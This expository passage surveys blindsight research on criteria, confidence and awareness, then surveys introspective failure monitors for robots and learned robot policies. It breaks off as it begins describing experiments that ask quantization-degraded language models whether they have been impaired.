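A year later Azzopardi and Cowey reported that the discrepancy disappeared when the stimuli moved. For moving stimuli, GY's extreme caution was enough to explain the difference between his denials and his guesses. Researchers usually measure the criterion from the neutral point halfway between the two averages, so the cautious person in the example has a criterion of 2. GY's criterion was 1.867 when he answered yes or no, and close to 0 when he had to choose.

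Azzopardi and Cowey later suggested that a shifting criterion might explain their result for stationary stimuli, even though the result looks like good evidence of unconscious vision. The formula assumes that the criterion is fixed. If it instead varies around 2.5 with a standard deviation of 1, the person says "yes" to about 14% of lights and 4% of blanks, and the formula gives a sensitivity of only about 0.7. Forced choices avoid this problem because they need no criterion. GY's answers also depended on his previous answers in a way that fits a shifting criterion.

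This leaves the question of why his criterion would be unstable for stationary stimuli but not for moving ones. Michel and Lau suggest that GY is sometimes conscious of movement, and that the experience gives him a reference point for his criterion. Phillips suggests that GY has used his blind side too little in daily life to develop a stable criterion. That could explain the difference only if he uses movement on that side more than stationary objects, and Michel and Lau point out there is no evidence that he does.

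### Replacing yes or no with a scale

If patients have faint experiences that they don't call seeing, a question with more than two possible answers might reveal them. Morten Overgaard and colleagues tried this in *Seeing without Seeing* with GR, a 31-year-old woman who was blind in the upper right quarter of her visual field after a haemorrhage. She was briefly shown a triangle, circle or square, and had to say which it was and whether she had seen it.

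In the blind quarter of her visual field, GR reported seeing 7 of 33 shapes and named six of them correctly. She also correctly named 12 of the 26 she said she had not seen, or 46%, where guessing would average 33%. The researchers then repeated the test with four possible answers: "not seen", "weak glimpse", "almost clear image" and "clear image". This time her accuracy rose with the clarity she reported, in both the blind quarter and the healthy part. When they counted only "clear image" as seeing, the results closely resembled those from the yes-or-no test, which suggests that she had been saying "yes" only to clear images.

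The change is less dramatic than it sounds. Someone guessing would get at least 12 out of 26 right about 12% of the time, so it is not certain that GR had blindsight in the first place. Even in the yes-or-no test, she was more accurate about the shapes she reported seeing (86%) than about those she reported not seeing (46%), but she reported seeing too few for the difference to be statistically significant.

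Mazzi, Bagattini and Savazzi (2016), in *Blind-Sight vs. Degraded-Sight*, add that the shapes appeared at 11 places and for three different lengths of time, so the "unseen" ones may simply have been the briefest or worst placed. They ran a larger experiment with SL, a woman of 45 whose left V1 was completely destroyed. Stimuli always appeared in the same place for 72 milliseconds, and each feature had two possible values, such as red or green. SL first did 320 trials per feature, saying each time whether she had perceived the feature or guessed. In a second experiment she rated her experience from 0 (none) to 3 (clear), and a fifth of the trials were blank. These are the percentages she got right, with an asterisk for scores reliably above 50%:

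| Feature | "Guessed" (two answers) | No experience (scale) | Brief glimpse (scale) | Almost clear (scale) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orientation | 57%* | 55% | 53% | Never reported |
| Colour | 60%* | 50% | 51% | Never reported |
| Contrast | 61%* | Too few trials | 66%* | 77%* |
| Moving grating | 53% | 53% | 48% | Too few trials |
| Moving bar | 55%* | 47% | 51% | Never reported |

Mazzi and colleagues conclude that SL has weak conscious vision because, when she used the scale, she never did reliably better than chance on trials where she reported no experience. But contrast was the only feature she could still judge, and she reported no experience on fewer than 1% of the contrast trials, so the trials with the scale didn't test whether she could judge contrast without awareness.

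The result for colour is a problem for their conclusion. If SL's correct guesses about colour had come from a faint experience, they should have reappeared among the brief glimpses, but her ability to judge colour vanished. The two experiments also used different questions. SL could truthfully answer both that she had guessed the colour and that she had glimpsed something. She was good at distinguishing stimuli from blanks, so she seems to have glimpsed that something was there, but not what it was.

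Graded scales can also lead researchers to overestimate awareness. Michel argues in *How (not) to underestimate unconscious perception* that many common procedures classify too little perception as unconscious. If researchers count every report above zero as awareness of the stimulus, they will count a subject who only vaguely sensed that something happened as having seen the color red.

### The argument for weak conscious vision

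The fullest case against unconscious vision comes from Phillips, in *Blindsight Is Qualitatively Degraded Conscious Vision*, published in 2021. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Whether people say they saw something depends on their criterion as well as on their experience.
2. People with blindsight use a very cautious criterion on their blind side.
3. Their denials therefore do not show that they experienced nothing.
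4. If they do have weak experiences, they should report awareness more often when something makes them less cautious, and their reports should become more frequent as their accuracy improves.
5. Both of these things happen.
6. A single conscious signal and a cautious criterion can explain the results, so there is no need to add a second, unconscious signal.

The best evidence for caution comes from an experiment by Stoerig and Barth, who flashed a bright spot at many places in GY's visual field. When they told him to press a button if he *saw* something, he hardly responded on his blind side. When they told him to press it if he was *aware* of something, he responded to the same spots across large parts of that side. Weiskrantz had a patient, EY, whose measured blind field almost disappeared after a similar change of wording.

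Expectation also makes a difference. In an experiment by Kentridge and colleagues, GY knew where a black circle would flash. At two places in his blind field he was right on 98% and 97% of trials and reported awareness on 65% and 62%. He said he was "seeing a lot". Zeki and ffytche tested him on moving stimuli in blocks of 50 trials, and in most blocks he either reported awareness and did well, or reported none and performed at chance. In some blocks he did well without reporting awareness. Azzopardi and Cowey thought he might have been bored or tired by then and stopped trying to describe faint impressions.

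Phillips also has to explain why someone would have an experience and deny it. One reason is that the remaining vision is very unlike normal sight. DB could tell an X from an O, but not a triangle with straight sides from one with curved sides, so he was probably responding to the angles of lines and not to shapes. GY could tell red from blue 92% of the time, but only 48% of the time if he opened his eyes after the colour had appeared. He seems to have detected how strongly something changed, not its colour. He has compared a moving stimulus to "a mouse under a blanket". Someone with an experience like that might reasonably say no when asked "did you see anything?"

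Another reason is specific to GY. He has thought of himself as blind on one side since childhood, and has spent much of his adult life taking part in research that is famous because he is supposed to see without awareness. Phillips suggests that this gives him a motive to avoid saying that he sees. This is possible but hard to test, and it would not apply to a patient who had never heard of blindsight.

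### Equal accuracy, different reports

Michel and Lau accept that people with blindsight are sometimes aware of something, but deny that this awareness explains their correct answers. Sensing only that an event has occurred gives a patient no basis for saying whether a line was vertical or horizontal, so awareness could explain above-chance answers about orientation only if the patient experienced the orientation. When GY pressed a button to report that he was "aware" of a spot, he may not have been relying on a visual experience, since he could have learned to notice his own eye movements in response to the spot. DB sometimes did better under conditions in which he acknowledged no experience at all, which is the opposite of what Phillips would expect.

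Michel and Lau's main evidence is a 2011 experiment by Persaud and colleagues, who weakened the stimuli on GY's healthy side until he was equally accurate on both sides. He still reported awareness on 43% of trials on the healthy side but only 3% on the blind side. Boredom or a cautious personality should have affected both sides equally. Michel and Lau also cite research in which healthy people found it hard to keep different criteria for different places.

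But equal accuracy does not guarantee equal experience. Phillips gives the example of a colour-blind driver who knows that a traffic light is red because the top lamp is lit. The driver may be as accurate as anyone else without experiencing red. Such a difference can also affect what healthy people report seeing. Lau and Passingham showed people a target, either a square or a diamond, followed by a mask, a second shape that made the target harder to see. People identified the target equally well whether the mask followed after 33 or 104 milliseconds, but reported seeing it less often at the shorter delay. Jannati and Di Lollo later pointed out that at 33 milliseconds the target and the mask blend into a single object. People could work out which target the blend contained and still be reluctant to say that they had seen the target.

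A more general objection is that matching signal strength before comparing awareness removes part of what the researcher wants to study, if a strong signal is part of what makes an experience conscious. *Is Signal Strength a Confound in Consciousness Research?* compares the matching to studying how height affects basketball while holding bone length constant. Michel and Lau reply that signal strength and consciousness can vary independently, as in blindsight. That may be a reasonable reply elsewhere, but it cannot help settle whether they vary independently in blindsight.

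Michel and Lau's most important argument is about what a criterion is. Phillips treats it as the point at which a person decides to *say* "yes". Michel and Lau propose that the brain also has a perceptual criterion, a level that activity must reach before there is any experience. Cells that respond to elephants sometimes fire when there is no elephant, but this does not make people see faint elephants. If damage to V1 leaves the signal below this perceptual criterion, GY answers cautiously because he has no experience of the stimulus.

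Some shifts in the criterion seem to be perceptual. In one illusion, extra beeps make people see extra flashes, and this appears in the data as a change of criterion. In another experiment, researchers altered the activity of V1 cells in mice unpredictably from trial to trial. This made the mice more or less ready to respond, with little effect on sensitivity, and they could hardly have changed their response strategy that quickly.

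Phillips had considered this possibility in the original article but preferred a single criterion for two reasons. It is simpler, and changing the instructions from "see" to "aware" seems more likely to affect what people say than what they experience. The examples from illusions and mice weaken the appeal to simplicity, because if the brain needs a perceptual criterion anyway, using it to explain blindsight adds nothing new. The effect of instructions is harder for Michel and Lau to explain, unless GY was reporting something other than a visual experience when he pressed the button.

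In a later piece, *Better methods won't achieve consensus*, Phillips doubts that improved experiments can resolve the disagreement until researchers agree on how sensitivity and bias relate to consciousness. That is probably right about the general question, but some narrower questions look answerable. Researchers could ask patients to rate their experience of the specific feature they are judging, over enough trials to include many ratings of zero. If patients still judged the feature reliably on the trials they rated zero, weak experience of it would be a much less plausible explanation.

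### Why bets and confidence do not escape the problem

A person needs a criterion for when to bet high, even though betting seems to avoid the question of what counts as seeing. Suppose the person with a sensitivity of 1, who is right in 76% of forced choices, bets high only when the difference between the two intervals is at least twice its standard deviation. This person bets high on about 10% of trials and is right on 97% of those, but is also right on 74% of the low bets. Someone who saw only the low bets might conclude that the person was answering correctly without knowing it, when the person just required strong evidence before betting high. Confidence ratings have the same weakness, because "fairly sure" can mean different amounts of evidence to different people.

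A task in which patients must do the opposite of what they would normally do has a similar problem. Persaud and Cowey asked GY to say in which of two places a pattern had *not* appeared. When the pattern was on his blind side and easy to detect, he wrongly chose its location 62% of the time, compared with 64% under ordinary instructions. Persaud and Cowey concluded that the information was unconscious, since he could not use it to avoid the pattern. Phillips replies that GY may have picked the place with the stronger signal as usual and switched only when he was sure he had seen something, which would hardly ever happen if his criterion was very cautious.

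Caution cannot explain everything about GY's bets, however. In the 2011 experiment he bet high equally often on his blind and healthy sides, so he was no more cautious on the blind side. But his bets on that side distinguished right answers from wrong ones less well. Michel and Lau take this to mean that he knew he generally did well on his blind side but could not judge individual answers. In the terms used for memory, he was reasonably well calibrated but had poor resolution.

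Poor resolution does not prove that he lacked experience, because some of the evidence might fade between the answer and the bet, or his criterion for betting might shift. People with normal vision also judge their answers less accurately than the theory predicts they could.

### A monitor still set for stronger signals

Yoshiaki Ko and Hakwan Lau proposed in 2012 that blindsight occurs because a second-order system, which interprets signals from the visual system, has not adjusted to those signals becoming weaker.

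Suppose, with invented numbers, that before an injury a blank produced an average of 10 units of activity and a light produced 14, and that the person said "yes" when activity was above 12. After the injury, a blank produces 2 units and a light produces 3. If the activity varies by about one unit, sensitivity is now 1, which is still enough to get 76% of forced choices right. But if the criterion stays at 12, the person will never report a light, because the best criterion would now be 2.5.

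This resembles the petrified self in Alzheimer's disease, in which people judge themselves by an outdated description. That description makes them overestimate their abilities, whereas an old criterion makes people with blindsight underestimate what they can detect.

Why would GY's criterion not have adjusted over several decades? Ko and Lau built a computer model that learned where to put its criterion. After a gradual loss of sensitivity the model found a good setting, but after a sudden, severe loss its criterion kept moving, like the wandering criterion that Azzopardi and Cowey suggested. Phillips thinks the idea is promising but questions the model's learning rule, and notes that much of the result may come from a workaround for cases in which the criterion became infinite.

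According to Derrien and colleagues, Ko and Lau propose that blindsight involves a disruption of the metacognitive system, which judges a person's own mental processes and depends on the prefrontal cortex. The injury need not be in the prefrontal cortex. In the example above, the injury changed only the signal, and the system that interprets the signal went wrong because nothing reset it.

The proposal explains why patients say "no" and have little confidence in their answers, but it doesn't necessarily explain a lack of experience. Abid (2019), in *Deflating inflation*, points out that Ko and Lau chose to explain patients' criteria and confidence ratings because they presumed these reflect awareness. Using their model to show that confidence and experience go together would therefore be circular.

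Confidence and experience can differ in ordinary life. A person with closed eyes can be certain that there is a wall ahead without seeing it. A philosophy student who has just read Descartes may doubt that anything in sight is real, though it all looks the same as before. Abid allows that seeing something usually makes people more confident that it is there, so low confidence is some evidence that they did not see it. In GY's case, low confidence would only weakly favour a lack of experience, because someone told for years that they are blind on one side has another reason for doubt.

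Healthy people make the opposite mistake at the edge of their vision. In research that Abid discusses, they were too ready to report a stimulus there, even though researchers told them on every trial whether they had been right. That makes it more plausible that a criterion can stay badly set despite plenty of feedback. Abid adds that superstitions persist just as much despite feedback, so the persistence of the mistake does not show that it is part of what people see.

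### Confidence that tracks accuracy at chance

If people judge their confidence using only the signal that produced their answer, those who perform at chance should be unable to tell which of their answers are right, because that signal carries no information about the stimulus.

*Blind Insight* (Scott, Dienes and colleagues, 2014) reported an exception. It combined eight experiments involving 450 students, using a task that did not test vision. Students memorised strings of letters, learned afterwards that the strings followed complicated rules, and then judged whether each of 60 or 64 new strings followed the same rules. They also rated their confidence in each judgement.

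It was difficult to find people who truly performed at chance, because some people with a low score are just unlucky and will do better on the next set of strings. Scott and colleagues therefore selected people by their scores on the early strings and analysed only their later answers. They first selected on the first half of the test, but the people they chose did better than chance in the second half. They then selected on the first three-quarters, which gave them 33 people whose accuracy in the final quarter was close to chance (d′ = −0.06).

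These 33 people were still more confident when they were right than when they were wrong (P = 0.028), and their confidence was about as informative as that of 165 people who had done better than chance. They were right 50% of the time when they had some confidence and 42% when they said they were purely guessing. Scott and colleagues suggest that some process detected errors and lowered people's confidence, but too late, or too separately from the original decision, to improve the answer.

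If this is correct, confidence judgements must use different information from the original answers, or use the same information differently. A monitor could then sometimes work when the ability it monitors does not, which is the reverse of blindsight.

The evidence is too weak to rely on by itself. The final quarter contained only 15 or 16 strings per person, and the researchers settled on that division after their first one failed. The analysis also left out more than half of the 450 students, because the formulas do not work for people who never gave certain kinds of answer. To check whether a wandering criterion could have hidden some real ability, the researchers simulated 1,000 experiments with a large amount of wandering. Accuracy fell as low as they had observed in only 0.2% of them. But that simulation cannot rule out a chance result in a small group.

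### What each answer implies about self-knowledge

If blindsight is weak conscious vision, patients already have some of the evidence they need to judge their ability correctly, but they leave it out of their reports because it is unlike the sight they remember or because they think it is useless. Better questions should then bring their self-assessment closer to their ability, as changing "see" to "aware" seemed to do for GY. The damage to V1 would have made the remaining experience so strange that patients misjudge how useful it is, rather than breaking a separate monitor.

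If patients have no experience of what they are guessing, better questions will not do much to improve their self-assessment. They can still learn about their ability from their scores, much as people learn their blood pressure from a machine. GY may have done this, since he bet high as often on his blind side as on his healthy side. But knowing that 70% of their answers are right does not help patients decide which ones to act on.

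Ko and Lau's account is compatible with either view of experience, but it has a different practical implication. If the monitor is still set for the signals it received before the injury, patients might improve with practice comparing their reports with what was really there. To support the account, the training would have to change their willingness to say "yes" and leave their sensitivity about the same. If their sensitivity also rose, the training would have improved their sight, and better reports would not show that the monitor had been wrongly set.

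## Robots that predict failures of their own perception

Introspective perception uses a learned model to predict when a robot's own perception is likely to be wrong. Engineers can train the model by comparing the output of the robot's vision system with what was really in front of the robot, over tens of thousands of images. Despite the name, many of these models use only the images that go into the vision system and don't examine the system itself.

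A robot needs such warnings because its planning software normally acts on whatever its vision software produces. Suppose a drone's vision system places a tree 12 m away when it is 4 m away. The planner may then choose a path through the trunk, even though the planner is working correctly. With a warning, the drone could look again, choose a different route or ask a person for help. Stopping is not always safe because, as *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) points out, a robot may be balancing or carrying a load.

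Neural networks do not reliably signal when their own perception is wrong. Salvi, Trapp and Weiss write in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) that changes in weather or light can make a network assign high confidence to a wrong answer or low confidence to a right one. The first error can cause a collision, and the second keeps the robot from doing its job.

### Where a monitor gets its evidence

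The easiest evidence to obtain comes from the perception system itself. Some systems produce a confidence score with each answer. Engineers can also train a deep ensemble, which is several copies of a network trained from different random starting points, and check whether their answers agree. Monte Carlo dropout is a similar method that runs one network several times, with a random selection of its units switched off each time. If three runs place a wall at 4.9, 5.0 and 5.1 m, the answer is probably sound, but it probably isn't if they place it at 3, 5 and 9 m. Networks trained on the same images can all make the same mistake, so agreement doesn't guarantee a correct answer. These checks also depend on the same camera and training as the perception system, and damage to the network may affect both perception and the check on it.

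A separate model can read the raw sensor data and predict whether the perception system will get an image wrong. This model depends on the same camera, but it keeps working if the perception network is damaged. However, it cannot detect the damage, because its prediction depends only on the image. If half the perception network stopped working, the model would give the same image the same score as before. Engineers therefore have to retrain the model whenever they change the perception system.

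Salvi and colleagues' monitor has a similar limitation. It learns rules for when perception is reliable, based on driving conditions such as the weather, the time of day and the contrast of the image. The monitor depends less on the camera if the weather report comes from outside the car, but it would still rate a newly damaged network as reliable on a clear day.

A second sensor, such as a lidar, which measures distance with a laser, can reveal a fault in either the camera or the network because the two distances will disagree. This is the closest equivalent to a patient checking by sight whether a paralysed arm has moved. However, extra sensors add cost and may fail together. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* notes that redundant parts may share software, communication links, calibration or power. The same scene can also mislead both sensors. For example, a glass door lets through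 both the lidar's laser light and the light that the camera records.

| Problem | Perception's own confidence or features | Separate model, same camera | Second sensor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading scene, such as a wet floor | Often misled too | Can warn if it has learned from similar scenes | Can warn unless the scene misleads both sensors |
| Faulty camera | Depends on the faulty image | Can warn if the image looks abnormal | Can warn |
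| Damaged perception network | May be damaged too | Cannot register the damage | Can warn |
| Failure of a shared computer or power supply | Fails too | Fails too | May fail too |

### A drone in a forest

Introspective perception got its name ten years ago, from Daftry, Zeng and colleagues (2016), in *Introspective Perception*. Earlier researchers had mostly estimated a vision system's reliability from its own output. Daftry and colleagues wanted to predict failures from the image alone, for a small drone that flew between trees using one forward-facing camera. They trained their monitor as follows:

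1. They mounted a stereo camera, which measures depth by comparing two views, next to the drone's ordinary camera.
2. The drone's vision system estimated depth from the ordinary camera and used it to judge which of a set of five-metre flight paths would hit something.
3. The stereo camera supplied the reference answer for the same paths.
4. Each image got a score equal to the proportion of paths that the vision system had judged correctly.
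5. A separate neural network learned to predict poor scores from the image and from the motion between successive frames.

They collected 60,000 images at several places in summer and winter, and used 50,000 for training and the rest for testing. They kept each continuous stretch of video in one set so that the test images would not be near-copies of the training images.

The researchers tested the monitor by ranking the images by predicted reliability, discarding the worst and measuring the average depth error on the rest. If eight of ten images had an error of 1 m and the other two had an error of 6 m, the average would be 2 m. A perfect monitor would discard the two bad images and bring the average down to 1 m, while one that ranked the images at random would leave it at about 2 m.

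The separate network did better than chance, and better than a monitor based on the vision system's uncertainty about its depth estimates. Daftry and colleagues repeated the comparison with two other depth systems. For the least reliable of the three, the uncertainty-based monitor did little better than chance, which they attributed to its dependence on that system.

That explanation is plausible, but the experiment did not rule out others. The three systems worked in different ways, so the least reliable one may have had a poor measure of uncertainty. The separate network was also trained on thousands of known failures, which the confidence score did not use.

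When the failure score was above 0.5 in flight, the drone moved sideways or up and down for three seconds to get a better view. It flew more than 1,000 m on average before a pilot had to intervene, much further than without the monitor. Good predictions were only part of the reason, because the researchers had designed these manoeuvres around known weaknesses of the vision system, such as trouble with sudden rotation. They could not count false warnings because they had no reference to check the warnings against during these flights.

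The monitor still used the same camera as the vision system. It warned about overexposed images and rapid turns because both leave visible traces. It also flagged open ground, which was not in its training data. But it could not have detected a camera fault that left the picture looking normal.

### Training a monitor without human labels

Rabiee and Biswas (2023), in *Introspective Perception for Mobile Robots*, turned the use of a reference into a general method. A robot records large amounts of overlapping data, and disagreements within those data can show where its perception went wrong:

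recorded error = perception's estimate − reference estimate

The reference can come from a better sensor that only a few robots in a fleet carry, or from a program too slow to use while the robot is moving, so no person has to label the images. For one monitor, a Kinect depth camera provided the reference for a stereo camera.

The reference can also come from later images. Many robots work out where they are by tracking distinctive points from frame to frame while building a map. After seeing a point from several positions, the robot can estimate the point's location more accurately and calculate the error in its earlier estimates. The edge of the robot's own shadow, for example, is sharp and easy to track, but it moves with the robot, which makes it an unreliable landmark. The monitor learned to treat shadows, reflections, glare and pedestrians as unreliable without being given a list of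 them.

Rabiee and Biswas used the monitor's predictions to give less weight to unreliable points. On more than 7 km of routes around a university campus, the robot travelled an average of 621 m between tracking failures, compared with 357 m without the monitor. Its position error fell from 9.2% to 5.9%. On a standard set of driving videos, where the original system never lost track, the monitor made almost no difference. On two simulated routes, it increased tracking failures. It rejected unreliable points during fast turns, when there were too few good ones to replace them.

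A robot can also use such predictions to choose a route. In *Competence-Aware Path Planning via Introspective Perception*, Rabiee, Basich and colleagues (2021) combined predicted depth errors with a map of possible paths. They reported over 80% fewer navigation failures than with planners that learned only from past failures.

### When the reference is wrong too

Rabiee and Biswas assume that the reference is close to the truth, and the route-planning study treats its depth camera as an oracle. If the reference has an error of its own, the monitor learns from the difference between the two:

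recorded error = perception's true error − reference's true error

In the table, a positive error means that perception placed a wall further away than the reference did.

| Perception | Reference | Recorded error | What the monitor learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 m | 5 m | 3 m | Perception is unreliable here (true) |
| 5 m | 8 m | −3 m | Perception is unreliable here (false) |
| 8 m | 8 m | 0 m | Perception is reliable here (false) |

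The last row describes the dangerous case. If a glass door misleads both sensors in the same way, the monitor learns to classify glass doors as safe, and training on more of them only reinforces the error.

Repeated trips can make this worse. In the route planner, each pass along a path updates the odds of failure:

new odds = old odds × odds suggested by the latest images ÷ starting odds

If the starting probability is 1% and the monitor estimates it at 0.1% on every pass, the robot's estimate falls to 0.1% after one pass, 0.01% after two and 0.001% after three. The robot's confidence grows without any new information because the formula treats each look at the same door as independent evidence. A collision would also update the odds, but a monitor is supposed to make it unnecessary to learn from collisions.

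For the monitor that learned from later images, Rabiee and Biswas checked that the camera's estimate of the robot's movement agreed statistically with a lidar's. This check guards against a bad reference, but it presumably also excludes the stretches where vision failed most completely. They argue that a monitor can learn about serious failures from small, common errors. For example, a shadow may disturb a few tracked points hundreds of times before it covers enough of the view to make the robot lose its position. The argument does not apply to failures that have no milder form.

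### Two networks looking at one image

If perception and the monitor are both neural networks that read the same image, they might fail on the same images. Rabiee and Biswas reply that the monitor has an easier task. An image may be too dark for one network to estimate depth, but another can easily recognise that it is too dark. This argument applies to images with visible problems, but not to misleading images that look normal.

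The test used a simulated city and GA-Net, a neural network that estimates depth from stereo images. Each monitor had to predict which depth estimates would be off by more than a metre, first on new routes through the city where GA-Net and the monitors had trained, then in a residential neighbourhood new to all of them. The F1 score balances missed failures against false alarms, and higher is better. The negative log-likelihood measures how poorly the predicted probabilities fit the actual errors, so lower is better.

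| Monitor | F1, familiar city | F1, new neighbourhood | Log-likelihood score, familiar city | Log-likelihood score, new neighbourhood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate network | 0.69 | 0.65 | −0.87 | −0.81 |
| Ensemble of three | 0.72 | 0.72 | −0.82 | −0.77 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.63 | 0.67 | −0.79 | −0.75 |

The separate network predicted the probabilities best in both places, but the ensemble was better at separating failures from successes. The separate network's performance also fell the most on both measures in the new neighbourhood. Training it separately did not prevent this drop, because neither it nor the depth network had been trained on data from there.

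Monitors that use the perception system's own uncertainty can therefore do much better than they did in the forest. However, the ensemble and dropout methods predicted almost no failures until the researchers adjusted them using known errors. The separate network was also about 15 times faster, which matters on a robot with limited computing power.

### What a network's features leave out

A monitor can check a network's features instead of comparing several runs. Features are the internal numbers that the network computes from an image on the way to its answer. If an image's features are far from those of the training images, the image is probably unfamiliar. But training favors information that helps with the network's task, so the network may discard information the monitor needs.

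*Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network* (2020) illustrates this with two measurements, *x*₁ and *x*₂, which both usually lie within a few units of zero. The correct answer depends only on whether *x*₁ is positive or negative, so a network can do its task perfectly while ignoring *x*₂. If its only feature is *x*₁, an ordinary input of (1, 0) and an abnormal one of (1, 1000) both produce the feature 1. A monitor that reads only this feature cannot distinguish the two inputs, because it receives the same number for both.

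Researchers call this feature collapse. *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (2021) explains that when familiar and unfamiliar inputs share the same features, the detector is confident about both. This can happen without any damage, because normal training removes the information the monitor would need to tell them apart.

Losing information about *x*₂ does no harm if *x*₂ has no bearing on the answer, because the network is still right about (1, 1000). But if *x*₂ is a medical measurement, a value of 1,000 may mean that an instrument is broken or that the usual rule does not apply to this patient. A robot could face the same problem with a tree reflected in still water. If its network computes the same features for the reflection as for a real tree, it will give both the same depth with the same confidence, though only one answer will be right.

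One remedy is to require the distance between two inputs' features to be at least a fixed fraction of the distance between the inputs. If the fraction were a tenth, the features for (1, 0) and (1, 1000) would have to be at least 100 units apart. *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021) reports that features with a similar constraint kept familiar and unfamiliar inputs apart in its example.

Another way to try to prevent collapse is to train the network to rebuild the input from its features. *Training, Architecture, and Prior for Deterministic Uncertainty Methods* (2023) found that this did not work, whereas constraints on distance reduced collapse. But retaining more information can hurt performance. In the same study, a network trained on handwritten digits performed worse on coloured digits when it was made to retain colour, which was irrelevant to the task.

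A monitor that reads the raw image avoids the information loss inside the perception network, but it then computes its own features. These will tend to preserve signs of the kinds of failure in its training data and may discard signs of others.

### Failure detectors for learned robot policies

Many recent robots use a policy, a single network that turns camera images and an instruction such as "stack the plates" directly into movements. The network may not produce a separate depth estimate to check, so newer monitors predict whether the whole task will fail. This covers more than errors of perception, since a robot can see a plate correctly and still drop it.

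*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes Sentinel, which checks for two kinds of failure. One part checks whether the movements the policy plans at one moment are consistent with those it plans the next, which can reveal erratic behaviour. A steady but useless plan would pass that check, so another part uses a vision-language model, which can answer questions about images, to judge from video whether the robot is making progress.

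In October 2026, Liu, Qing and colleagues (2026), in *ReAP*, compared several detectors on four policies, with 96 or 150 test runs for each. The detectors get their evidence from different places:

- STAC, the consistency check from Sentinel, reads the policy's planned movements. Diff-DAgger and ACCEL read signals from the process that generates those movements.
- SAFE reads the policy's internal features, and the comparison includes two versions of it.
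- RND and LogpZO measure how far a run departs from successful ones. They too apparently use the policy's features, because their reported running times include the time needed to run the policy.
- FIPER combines the unfamiliarity of what the robot observes with uncertainty about its movements.
- ReAP has one part that reads only the camera images, using a general-purpose vision network called DINOv2. Another part predicts what a planned movement will lead to, and the complete system raises an alarm if either part does.

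The main score rewards early warnings and penalises false alarms:

score = ½ × (average share of a failed run still left at the first alarm + share of successful runs without an alarm)

A missed failure counts as zero. A detector that never raises an alarm and one that always raises an alarm immediately both score 0.5. A detector that catches every failure halfway through, without false alarms, scores 0.75.

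| Detector | OpenVLA | π0 | π0.5 | Fast-WAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STAC | Not applicable | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Diff-DAgger | Not applicable | 0.45 | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| ACCEL | Not applicable | 0.63 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| RND | 0.58 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.54 |
| LogpZO | 0.48 | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| FIPER | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.54 |
| SAFE (MLP version) | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.55 |
| SAFE (LSTM version) | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.56 | 0.58 |
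| ReAP, images only | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| ReAP, complete | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.65 |

The detectors that use only the policy's planned movements mostly scored about 0.5, no better than a detector that never raises an alarm. Similarly, in the forest, the vision system's own uncertainty predicted its errors poorly. The image-only part of ReAP also beat both versions of SAFE on three of the four policies.

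Evidence from outside the policy is not always much better. On OpenVLA, most of ReAP's advantage over SAFE seems to come from how it processes the images, not from where it gets its evidence. ReAP learned a more elaborate summary of the images than SAFE used for the policy's features. When Liu and colleagues simply averaged the DINOv2 features instead, the score fell from 0.67 to 0.635, barely above the 0.622 of the better SAFE version. On a real robot, SAFE was slightly better at predicting failures in folding cloth (0.62 against 0.60), while ReAP was better for stacking plates and picking up cubes. Each of those tests had only 40 runs.

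ReAP's detector is also only partly independent of OpenVLA. OpenVLA's visual system includes DINOv2, according to Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*. The detector runs its own copy of DINOv2, so damage to OpenVLA's network would not spread to it. But both start with the same kind of features from the same cameras, so they may miss the same details in an image.

### Damaging the camera or the network

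These comparisons mostly test monitors on difficult scenes and ordinary failed attempts. To find out whether one fault can disable both perception and its monitor, researchers would have to damage a camera or a trained network by known amounts and count how many more failures each monitor misses. No published experiment seems to have done this. *What Would Removing This Corruption Change?* (2026) addresses the related problem of attributing a robot's failures to corrupted input, which is different from testing whether a monitor still works.

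*Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (Grewal, Tonella and Stocco, 2024) reports the closest test. It compared ensembles and dropout with two older monitors on more than 70 simulated drives with over 250 failures. Some failures came from conditions such as snow or darkness, and others from driving networks that researchers had altered to imitate software faults. One of the older monitors was SelfOracle, which *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019) introduced. SelfOracle compresses and reconstructs each camera image, and a poor reconstruction suggests an unfamiliar scene.

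Ensembles and dropout detected 6% to 15% more failures than the older monitors. Grewal and colleagues point out that monitors like SelfOracle are less sensitive to faults in the driving network because they never examine it. But the overall figures combine tests in bad weather with tests of altered networks, so they don't show how much each contributes to the difference. The alterations imitate faults that arise during development, for example from too little training data, whereas a stroke damages a system that used to work.

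For some monitors, the effect of damage follows from the design. The depth monitor that Rabiee and Biswas trained with a Kinect reads only the left image of the stereo pair, but the robot calculates depth from both:

depth = focal length × distance between the cameras ÷ shift of the object between the two images

In an invented but realistic example, a focal length of 700 pixels, cameras 0.12 m apart and a shift of 14 pixels give a depth of 6 m. If a knock turns the right camera by a third of a degree, the shift could fall to 10 pixels and the calculated depth would rise to 8.4 m. The left image would not change, so neither would the monitor's score. The Kinect could reveal the error, but the robot may no longer be carrying it, because this design uses it only to supply training data.

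## Language models asked whether they have been degraded

A language model is a neural network that produces text, so researchers can ask it about its own condition, as a doctor asks a patient. In *Anosognosia in LLMs* (October 2026), Izawa, Minegishi and Yamakata questioned models they had degraded in a known way, to find out whether the models would fail to report the change, as patients with anosognosia do.

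### Degrading a model by a known amount

A model's weights are the numbers, usually billions of them, that determine what it produces. Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits, which saves memory but makes the weight less exact. In the simplest method, round-to-nearest, software divides the weights into small groups and rounds each weight to one of a set of evenly spaced values. Khan, L and Misri (2026), in *Bits or permutations?*, give the spacing as

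step = largest weight in the group, ignoring its sign ÷ (2^(bits − 1) − 1)

If the largest weight is 0.70, the step is 0.70 ÷ 7 = 0.1 with 4 bits, but only 0.70 ÷ 127 ≈ 0.0055 with 8 bits. Four invented weights would then change as follows:

| Original (16 bits) | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|
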